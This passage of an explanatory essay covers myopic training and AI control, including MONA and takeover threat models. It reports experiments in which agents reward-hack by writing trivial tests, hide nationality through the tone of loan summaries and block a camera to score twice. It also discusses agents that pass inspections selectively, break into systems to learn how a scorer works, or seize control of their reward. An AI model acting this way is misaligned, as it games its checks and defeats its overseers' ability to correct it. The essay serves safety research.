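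The simplicity argument also depends on the goal being about a result in the world, so that a time limit would be an extra condition. Carlsmith notes that a model might instead care that its answer is honest and be indifferent to anything the answer causes. That goal doesn't need a time limit to keep it within the episode. Similarly, "show what this reader will click on" is about as simple as "get clicks". Experiments show that agents can learn a different goal from the one their designers rewarded. Højmark and colleagues cite an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level and learned to run to the right. But running to the right is not a longer-term goal than collecting the coin.

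Training might also lengthen a goal's horizon *because* this raises reward. Suppose a science assistant wants to satisfy its curiosity within the episode, and this sometimes distracts it from what training rewards. If it instead wanted to satisfy its curiosity over many years, it might do exactly what training rewards to keep that goal intact, and so score higher. Carlsmith doubts that gradient descent could easily find this change, because each of its tiny adjustments has to improve the score, and a slightly longer horizon may be too short to make the strategy worthwhile. He compares it to slightly altering the synapses of a man who wants to spend time with his family to make him devoted to the far future. He doesn't rule it out, because people have wrongly assumed before that small steps couldn't achieve something, as with the evolution of eyes.

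### Raters who look ahead

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that an immediate reward can depend on a forecast of the distant future. Suppose a policy chooses a newspaper's front pages, and an editor scores each page on the day it appears by how many subscribers she expects it to bring over the next year. Training credits each page only with that day's score. But a policy that can forecast subscriptions can also predict the editor's score, so training may produce a policy that forecasts subscriptions and chooses pages accordingly.

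In the MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues prove that one-step training can in principle match fully far-sighted training. If an overseer scores each action by its immediate reward plus the reward that the best possible policy would collect afterward, the learner learns an optimal policy for the whole sequence.

Whether such a learner steers its audience depends on which future clicks the overseer counts. When a politics follower visits the news site, an overseer who counts all expected clicks scores the football report at 1.3 and the election report at 1.2, so even a learner with a discount factor of zero will show the football report and drive the reader away. Another overseer might give no credit for replacing readers and count only the clicks the original reader would make on a second visit. The football report then scores only 1.0, so the same learner shows the election report and keeps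 the reader.

However, a policy can earn high scores without forecasting anything, since it might learn only which layouts the editor likes. If her forecasts are wrong, training favours pages she expects to increase subscriptions over pages that actually would. Changing the policy's beliefs about subscribers, as Højmark and colleagues did with beliefs about graders, could show whether it was acting for subscriptions or only for the editor's approval.

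### MONA

Farquhar and colleagues turned this dependence on the rater into a safeguard. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In state $s$, the learner chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The method is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward in an unwanted way through steps that work only in combination. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes credit from the last step back to the first, so it can find plans that nobody understands. Under MONA, the first step of such a plan gets no credit for the later reward unless the overseer sees the step as useful.

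The group compared the two methods in three environments, giving both the same rewards. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Another language model rated the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness. After about 500 training steps, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent got less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

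In the second environment, the same kind of model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned the applicant's nationality. In the data the experimenters built, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average score without using nationality was $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$, which is about what the MONA agent scored. The other agent scored higher by describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones and then deciding according to the tone. When the experimenters changed only the nationality on the applications, this second agent's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's did not.

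The monitor probably did not cause this concealment. In one run, the experimenters accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still encoded nationality in the tone. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, and the designers want only one box in the hole. An agent with a long enough horizon learns to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the rates from data that the original group had released for its neural-network version:

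| | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Delivers one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0% | 99.9% |

These figures confirm what the released data contain, but they don't come from a new training run. Farquhar's group also started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the agent learned to stop blocking it. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training rewards, because the agent already knew how to block the camera, so a failure to discover that strategy can't explain the result.

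### The overseer's foresight

In the grid world, the overseer's estimates came from a policy that already did the task as intended. When Farquhar and colleagues removed the estimates, agents needed a longer optimisation horizon to do the task at all. MONA therefore still relies on foresight, but more of it has to come from the overseer and less from the learner's optimisation. In terms of causal influence diagrams, the learner has an instrumental control incentive on the current state, the current reward and the overseer's approval, but not on any later state or reward.

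A learner trained with MONA may miss good plans that its overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that leading players at first took for a blunder. Farquhar's group thinks MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because no human overseer would have predicted its value. In 2025, the group advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because it thought developers could usually detect and correct reward hacking before it did serious harm.

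MONA also fails if the overseer's approval depends on what happens next. In a variant of the loan task, a frozen model made the decision from the learner's summary, and the result of that decision served as the approval. The learner again conveyed nationality through the summary's tone, because the tone influenced the frozen model. At the extreme, an overseer who waits for the outcome and rewards the earlier action for it turns MONA into ordinary reinforcement learning. The safest overseers judge in advance whether an action seems useful, although the learner can still gain by making a bad action look good to them.

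Heath replaced the exact estimates in Camera Dropbox with ones that an imperfect overseer might provide. One classifier estimated the probability that an action was part of the intended behaviour, another the probability that it was part of the camera trick, and the learner's reward was the difference between them. The best run with such an overseer showed no reward hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat, so the result doesn't establish that MONA stays safe with a learned overseer.

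Heath names content recommendation as a possible use for MONA. The main difficulty would be finding an overseer that approves of what is valuable to users rather than what keeps them engaged. An overseer that mistook engagement for value could teach a myopic recommender to steer its own inputs.

### Imitating people who plan

MONA affects only what reinforcement learning rewards. Farquhar and colleagues warn that if developers have given a model a character, it may follow longer plans that MONA training never encouraged. A model could learn such plans by imitation, because the people whose text it learns to predict often act for distant outcomes.

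*How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that working out how the opponent will reply helps to predict the next move in a recorded chess game. Working out what people's actions will lead to may likewise help to predict texts in which they run companies or election campaigns. A recommender could also acquire a long-term strategy by copying someone who has one. Suppose an editor spent years building a football readership by showing football reports to everyone. A recommender that learned to copy the editor's choices would drive politics followers away as the editor did, even though its training scored only whether each choice matched the editor's.

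Some evidence suggests that language models prepare for words they have yet to predict. When a passage mentions the Eiffel Tower, a model retrieves facts such as the tower's location at once, although it may not need them until much later. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* also describes an informal experiment with four ordinary models and four modified ones, ranging from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. In the modified models, training could not adjust the calculations at one word to improve predictions of later words. This barely affected the smallest model's performance, but the loss in performance grew with model size. The essay gives no figures, and both findings concern preparation within a passage, which is much less than acting to change the world.

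It is also unclear whose plan an imitator carries out. A model that continues a politician's diary may write about gaining power, but the power would be for the politician, and the model could next write a gardener's diary that shows no such ambition. *Open Problems with Myopia* adds that a myopic imitator would reproduce human planning but would not give someone a simple plan just to make that person easier to imitate later. Likewise, the recommender that copied the editor might be just a habit recommender.

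### Copies that reason alike

An agent that cares only about the current episode might still benefit later episodes if it expects its predecessors to have reasoned as it does. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes an agent that finds a button in every episode. Pressing it brings a reward of 1 now and −10 in the next episode. Suppose the agents in successive episodes know they are near-copies of each other. If one of them presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, leaving it with $1 - 10 = -9$. If it refuses, its predecessor probably refused too, and it gets 0. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its predecessor's choice will therefore refuse, even though pressing would add 1 to its current reward and it gives no weight to the next episode.

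Uncertainty about time can have a similar effect. Suppose the penalty of 10 instead falls on every episode after the thousandth. An agent that doesn't know which episode it is in, and expects its copies to choose as it does, should refuse if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the thousandth episode has passed.

The agents in Krueger's prisoner's dilemma showed that correlation with one's own past can lead to cooperation without any reasoning. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* doubts that the usual training methods would produce agents that reason their way to cooperation from such a correlation. Whatever the predecessor did, pressing the button earns 1 more than refusing, so gradient updates on individual actions favour pressing. The commenter expects cooperation mainly where something selects among whole policies, as population-based training does. An agent might still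 refuse if it never encountered such a button in training, or if it worked out the argument for refusing after training.

The argument also assumes that the agent tries to maximise its reward, which is disputed. A recommender would need a great deal of self-knowledge to act on this argument, because it would have to infer that preparing an easier audience for tomorrow's version makes it more likely that yesterday's version prepared one for today. The essay suggests designing agents that always defect against their own copies, but one commenter thought this might be about as hard as giving them the right goals.

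### Selection by developers

People can also act as an outer loop by choosing which version of a system to keep, and they may favour versions that have made their readers more predictable. For example, a company might build 16 versions of its recommender, try each on a separate group of readers for three months and keep the one with the most clicks at the end.

This selection is weak compared with gradient descent. Choosing one of 16 versions provides at most $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits of information, so a company that did this every month would provide at most 48 bits in a year. That might be enough to select for a tendency some versions already have, such as favouring lurid headlines, but it seems far too little to build a complicated plan from nothing.

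The tendency must also pass from one version to the next. This may happen if the developers continue training the winner or train its successor to imitate it. If they keep only the winner's settings and train a new network, they can select only for tendencies that those settings reliably produce.

Redwood Research considers which motivations would do best if success means having influence through deployment. A model might seek this influence, or something that leads closely to it. It might instead seek something it could achieve only by having the influence. Or it might have a mixture of unrelated motives that happen to produce the same behaviour. If all three kinds of model behave alike while the developers are watching, the developers cannot tell them apart from results alone, as is also true of selection during training.

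### Language-model training in 2026

A language model's training horizon varies by stage. The first stage, in which the model predicts existing text, is consequence-blind, but becomes less so as more of that text comes from earlier language models. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* predicted that such text would make up a growing share of training data. If people publish the outputs they like best, they also select, probably without meaning to, which of a model's habits its successors will learn.

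When developers train a model on ratings of single replies, an episode can be as short as one reply. Multi-step reinforcement learning has longer episodes, and in 2025 Farquhar and colleagues described how it was increasingly being used with language models and how its horizons were getting longer. An agent that writes software may run dozens of commands before a set of tests determines its reward, and all those commands belong to one episode, even if the task takes hours. A model trained on long tasks is myopic only in the weaker sense that it gets no credit for what happens after the task ends. It can learn to plan within the task without any of the indirect routes above.

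Those routes matter for effects that outlast the task, such as a change in what users will want next month. Some of these effects may influence which models developers choose, for instance through usage patterns like those OpenAI considered before it released the GPT-4o update. But developers also choose models for their accuracy, speed, cost and safety, and differences in these could obscure a tendency to change users. Selection might therefore favour that tendency only slightly in any one release.

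## Whether only long-horizon agents threaten humans

A recommender that slowly makes its readers easier to predict may harm them, but it isn't competing with anyone for control. Many researchers who fear that people could lose control of AI think the danger comes from long-horizon systems, which plan far ahead. They argue that people who stand to lose control will notice and resist, so a system can defeat them only by following a plan that accounts for their resistance. A system follows such a plan only if it prefers some future states of the world to others. On this view, a system trained for immediate results has no such preferences, so it may cause accidents but won't work against us.

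### Short-term tools, boxed agents and disinterested predictors

In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman write that systems with only short-term goals "cannot by design" have long-term ones, such as killing all humans. By a long-term goal, they mean one that takes planning on the scale of a takeover, which might involve founding companies and winning political campaigns in several countries. They count winning a chess game and writing software to a specification as short-term goals. They accept that short-term systems carry many risks, including misuse, and deny only that such systems would take control.

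Barak and Edelman also doubt that long-horizon agents would win against people with powerful short-term AI systems. They argue that superior intelligence should help less the further ahead one has to plan, just as elaborate weather models lose their advantage over simple ones as the forecast period grows. They also cite Swedish army tests on which the heads of large companies average 6.7 and doctors 7.4. These scores are weak evidence about what a far more capable planner could achieve, because they reflect whom companies appoint. A commenter on the essay counters that a long-horizon agent would need to find only one plan that gave it a significant advantage.

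In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues take the threat from long-horizon agents more seriously. An advanced agent that aims to maximise its reward has a strong incentive to take people out of the loop if they may at some point withhold that reward. Michael Cohen explained on the Center for AI Policy podcast in October 2024 that even an agent that had seized control of its reward could lose it again. The chance of this never falls to zero, so the agent can always gain by using more energy to reduce it.

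The article proposes that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable *long-term planning agents*. Cohen defines these as algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer those they expect to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. He allows that some might be "magnificent" rather than dangerous, but nobody knows how to build those. Testing can't identify them either, because testers can't safely give a capable agent a real chance to escape, and an agent that recognises a fake chance will behave well until its developers deploy it.

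Cohen has also designed a short-horizon alternative. An agent talks with a person in a sealed room and tries to maximise only its reward for the current episode. To leave, the person presses a button that ends the episode before the door opens, so nothing the agent causes outside can affect that reward. The design depends on the sealed room as well as the short horizon. A news recommender could hardly work this way, since its articles have to reach readers. In *The loss of control of AI*, Cohen (2026) lists myopia among several ways to remove the incentive to take over, but says they all seem to make a system less capable. He concludes that countries may have to coordinate to avoid a race to the bottom.

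Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the *Science* article, wants to remove goals from the central system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) set out his proposal for a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without acting on it. LawZero, which is developing the system, has since described it in more detail. According to Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, agency depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the actions available to a system. They aim for high intelligence while limiting the other two. Their training signal must be myopic and carry no information about a prediction's consequences. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts this with training assistants to please, which teaches them to "care" about the effects of their outputs.

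These proposals restrict different things. Barak and Edelman's short-term systems may drive cars and trade shares, and Cohen's boxed agent pursues reward within an episode, whereas Bengio's predictor isn't supposed to pursue anything. A recommender trained on single clicks would count as short-term for Barak and Edelman, but it isn't boxed. Whether it would meet Bengio's condition depends on how its developers choose between versions.

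### What the case for Scientist AI covers

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call training *consequence-invariant* if it never selects a predictor for the effects of using its predictions. A news site could still retrain its click predictor on yesterday's clicks, because the condition allows a new training run to treat past outcomes as ordinary data. But the site couldn't keep whichever version had made the fewest errors after a month in use. The condition also rules out the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, which copied learners that had scored well on data they had helped to cause.

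The safety argument concerns harms that are hard to cause by accident, because many predictions would have to be wrong in a coordinated way. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most

$$C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Here $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest proportion of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, among randomly initialised networks. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that proportion. If the proportion were one in a billion and training could multiply it by 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be small because coordinated errors rarely arise by chance, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small because no training signal leads towards such errors. They call their arguments semi-formal.

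One of their examples shows what consequence-invariance does and doesn't prevent. A number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. As long as the predictor announces a probability between ¼ and ¾ that the number will rise, that becomes the true probability. The predictor can therefore push the number around while always being right. Let $b(z)$ be the amount by which the announced probability exceeds one half when the number is $z$. Up and down are mirror images in this world, so a consequence-invariant predictor has to satisfy

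$$b(-z) = -b(z)$$

A predictor that meets the symmetry condition can't steer the number to 5 from every starting point. If it pushed up from −3, it would have to push down from 3, away from the target. But it could push towards zero from both sides, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. This gap matters because input steering may favour predictability without favouring a direction, and a number that keeps returning to zero is easier to predict than one that wanders. Training wouldn't favour this predictor over another accurate one, but the symmetry condition doesn't exclude it.

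Even if a predictor has no preferences, someone must decide how to use its predictions. In the newspaper example, where a published bank-run probability of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 would prove accurate, the code around the predictor could select 0.1 because it predicts the least harm. Bengio and colleagues allow such choices if the criteria are explicit and people can audit them, so written rules rank the outcomes instead of the network.

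The complete system may also be an agent even if the predictor isn't. In an interview with Wiblin, Bengio accepts that people want agents and are building them, and suggests using the predictor in the short term to improve the guardrails around them. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the predictor as one part of a wider system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

### Steering without a preference

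Barak and Edelman discuss a case that closely resembles input steering. A system that writes software earns reward when its code passes tests, and once deployed, it also writes the tests for its later work. It could write a faulty test, lose reward on that task and then get high rewards on later ones. They consider this worry unfounded because training maximises the reward for each task separately.

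Krueger and colleagues built the same trade into their unit tests. Learners rarely made the trade without an outer loop but often made it with one, so the results only partly support Barak and Edelman. Their essay allows for such cases, since it claims that a long-term goal will emerge reliably from short-term training only if it is correlated with or causally related to the training objective. The link between an agent's policy and its previous move in the prisoner's dilemma was a correlation of this kind. Barak and Edelman also concede in a footnote that training in short episodes might accidentally produce long-term goals, but they think avoiding this would be easier than giving a long-term agent the right goals.

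But the unit tests are consistent with the premise that short-horizon systems lack preferences about the future. The cooperative agents' policy was a single number, so the agents couldn't rank future states. The tests refute a stronger claim, easily confused with the premise, that a system without such preferences will have no systematic effect on the future, and such an effect is enough to do harm.

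Their results also don't settle whether an agent must plan in order to oppose people. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* cites them as evidence that a discount factor of zero does not adequately define myopia, but still holds that non-obvious deception usually requires foresight and long-term planning. A learner that gives up reward now for an easier task later is not necessarily deceiving anyone.

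Barak and Edelman's own definition of a goal weakens the premise about preferences. Under that definition, an agent has a goal if, in hindsight, the simplest explanation of its actions is that it was trying to achieve that goal. Suppose a recommender treats a thousand kinds of reader differently, and the simplest summary of its choices is that they replace unpredictable readers with predictable ones. The recommender then has a goal about its audience, even if nothing inside it represents that audience. That goal would still be far from what they call long-term.

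Not every long-term goal sets a system against people. Carlsmith imagines a model that does well in training because it wants its developers to get pay rises. A scheming model instead does well in training as a way to gain power for itself or other AIs. Carlsmith expects goals that require vast resources, such as maximising something over all of space and time, to lead to scheming much more reliably.

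### Drift, rediscovery and foresight

Suppose the editors of the news site notice that readers who follow politics are leaving, so they require every page to include an election report. Whether this works depends on why the readers were leaving.

The developers may have trained the recommender only on single clicks, and it may have shown football because most visitors click on it. In that case the loss of politics followers was *unintended drift*. Since training didn't reward the loss, it won't favour ways around the rule. The audience may still drift in another direction, but training isn't pushing it back to where it was.

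Suppose an outer loop keeps the versions with the highest click rates, and click rates rise when politics followers leave. The rule blocks one way of driving them off, but the incentive remains. Some version will happen to choose dull election reports or put them at the bottom of the page, and the outer loop will copy it, so training will have produced steering again. Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot similarly learned a new tactic after a filter stopped it from lying.

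*Strategic opposition* requires a policy that predicts the rule. Such a policy might show plenty of election reports while the editors study the problem, so that they decide no rule is necessary.

Rediscovery works by trial and error, though it can look like opposition because each fix leads to a new evasion. If one small change in 10,000 gets around the new rule and the outer loop tries 20 changed versions a day, it will take about 500 days on average to find one. The outer loop can copy that version only after it has evaded the rule in practice, which gives the editors a chance to notice. A policy that could work out the rule's weakness in advance might need no failed attempts. Bacteria can also become resistant to one antibiotic after another through trial and error, but they don't suppress a patient's symptoms so that the doctor will end the treatment early.

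Selection can produce behaviour that looks like foresight when the same check recurs. If the editors inspect the site on the first of every month and remove versions that fail, the survivors may include some that behave differently on that date. These versions would still fail an inspection on a random day. An agent that understood the purpose of inspections could look for signs of one it had never encountered. This is why Cohen distrusts methods that rely on tricking an agent. They might work for years on agents that don't recognise a test, then fail on the first agent that does.

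A myopic learner can cause drift on its own. It can also rediscover steering if an outer loop reveals the incentive, or if the effect occurs within a single step, as with flattery. Neither is strategic opposition, which would require the policy to learn to plan in some other way, such as by imitating people who plan.

Trial and error also limits what rediscovery can achieve. Bengio and colleagues compare a complicated harm to a needle in a haystack, which a search can find reliably only with a signal of how close it is. An outer loop searching for a predictable audience has such a signal, because its score rises a little each time an unpredictable reader leaves. A takeover that raises the score only once it is complete provides no such signal. Barak and Edelman make the related point that, in reinforcement learning, the chance of reaching a distant reward can fall exponentially with the number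 of steps. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, about 60% of ten-step attempts will succeed, but only 0.6% of hundred-step attempts will.

Influence that grows gradually, by contrast, can be rewarded at every step. If a site's click rate rises as readers come to depend on it, selection can favour greater dependence month after month, even if no version of the site plans for it.

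### Goals that fit inside an episode

A short horizon prevents a takeover only if the episode is short compared with what the agent can do in that time. Suppose an agent earns 0.9 points an hour by doing its job. To seize control of its reward, it would have to work for 100 hours without earning anything, after which it would get 1 point an hour. If we ignore the risk of failure, seizing control pays over an episode of $T$ hours when

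$$T - 100 > 0.9\,T$$

The episode would therefore have to last more than 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. For an agent that earns only 0.1 points an hour at its job, 112 hours would be enough. If the first agent worked ten times as fast and could seize control in 10 hours, its threshold would fall to 100 hours. So no fixed episode length is safe for every agent, and episodes must be shorter for faster agents.

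A goal that fits inside an episode can also lead to serious harm without a takeover. For example, an AI agent with three days to do well on a hacking test might break into an outside company's systems to find out how the test's scorer works.

The agent may care about nothing beyond the test. But it isn't strictly myopic, because most of the steps in a break-in lead to reward only later, and training with a discount factor of zero would give them no credit. In this example, acting against people still takes planning, but only for a goal days away.

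Barak and Edelman could reply that their essay is only about takeovers, and a break-in is not a takeover. Still, doing well in a three-day test is clearly a short-term goal in their sense. The motive in a real case might also be hard to establish, because an agent might study a scorer in the same way whether it wanted to raise its score on this occasion or on later ones.

Rules based on an agent's horizon might not cover such systems. A developer could argue that an agent built for three-day tasks isn't designed to plan over a long horizon and so falls outside Cohen's definition. *Position* (2025) proposes regulating agents based on the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. Such a rule could cover an agent that takes hundreds of steps without supervision, even if its goal expires soon.

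### When the judges change too

Those who worry mainly about long-horizon agents can reasonably reply that people can notice and correct drift because nothing is trying to stop them, whereas an agent working against them may hide the evidence or resist correction. The news site's editors can check how many politics followers have left and change the recommender. Even if the recommender learns to cause the same drift again, the editors can learn from each failure.

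The reply assumes that the people who judge the results keep their standards while the system changes other things. Suppose the recommender reduces readers' interest in politics by 2% a year, and the editors investigate any fall of more than 5%. If they compare each year with the one before, they will never investigate, even though a third of the interest will be gone after 20 years. If they always compare with the first year, they will investigate in the fourth year, when interest is about 6% below where it started.

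A fixed baseline reveals the change, but someone still has to decide whether it was bad. Readers who have lost interest in politics may sincerely say that the site has improved. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the long-horizon recommender did well only when judged by the tastes it had produced. If the editors read the site every day, or the company hires from among its readers, their idea of a good front page may shift in the same direction as the readers'. An opponent has to prevent people from making a correction, whereas drift can leave them free to make one but no longer wanting to.

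Safeguards that check one output at a time may also miss gradual changes. In Bengio and colleagues' design, the guardrail withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the *log-odds* of a specified harm, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$ for a probability $p$, by a set amount. If the limit is 0.01 and each of 5,000 predictions raises the log-odds by 0.001, the guardrail releases them all. If their effects add up, the log-odds rises by 5, and a risk of 1 in 1,000 becomes about 13%. The paper also sets a limit on the risk of the whole deployment, but its argument assumes that an accurate predictor behind the guardrail would stay within that limit.

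The designers also have to specify the harm in advance. They would have to say which changes in what readers want are harmful, which is hard because people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. Fornasiere and colleagues mention the influence of recommendation algorithms on public discourse as a cautionary example, and add that rapid disturbances to a complex ecosystem can be catastrophic even when each individual change looks minor.

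Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe how humanity could lose control gradually and without hostility. People hand over important decisions to AI systems and come to depend on them, until humanity has lost its influence over the future and has no realistic way to regain it. They stress that delegation alone isn't enough, because the loss isn't permanent as long as people can replace the systems and revise the arrangement. Readers of a single news site can usually go elsewhere, but they would have fewer alternatives if most sites used similar recommenders and changed their readers in the same way.

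The editors can also consult records of what readers wanted before the recommender arrived, and people it hasn't changed, such as a group that has never used it. A long-horizon opponent might single out that group and change its members' minds if it had something to gain from their verdict, but drift won't. The editors would have to set the group up before the readers changed, though, and still be willing to listen to it years later, when its members' tastes might seem out of date.
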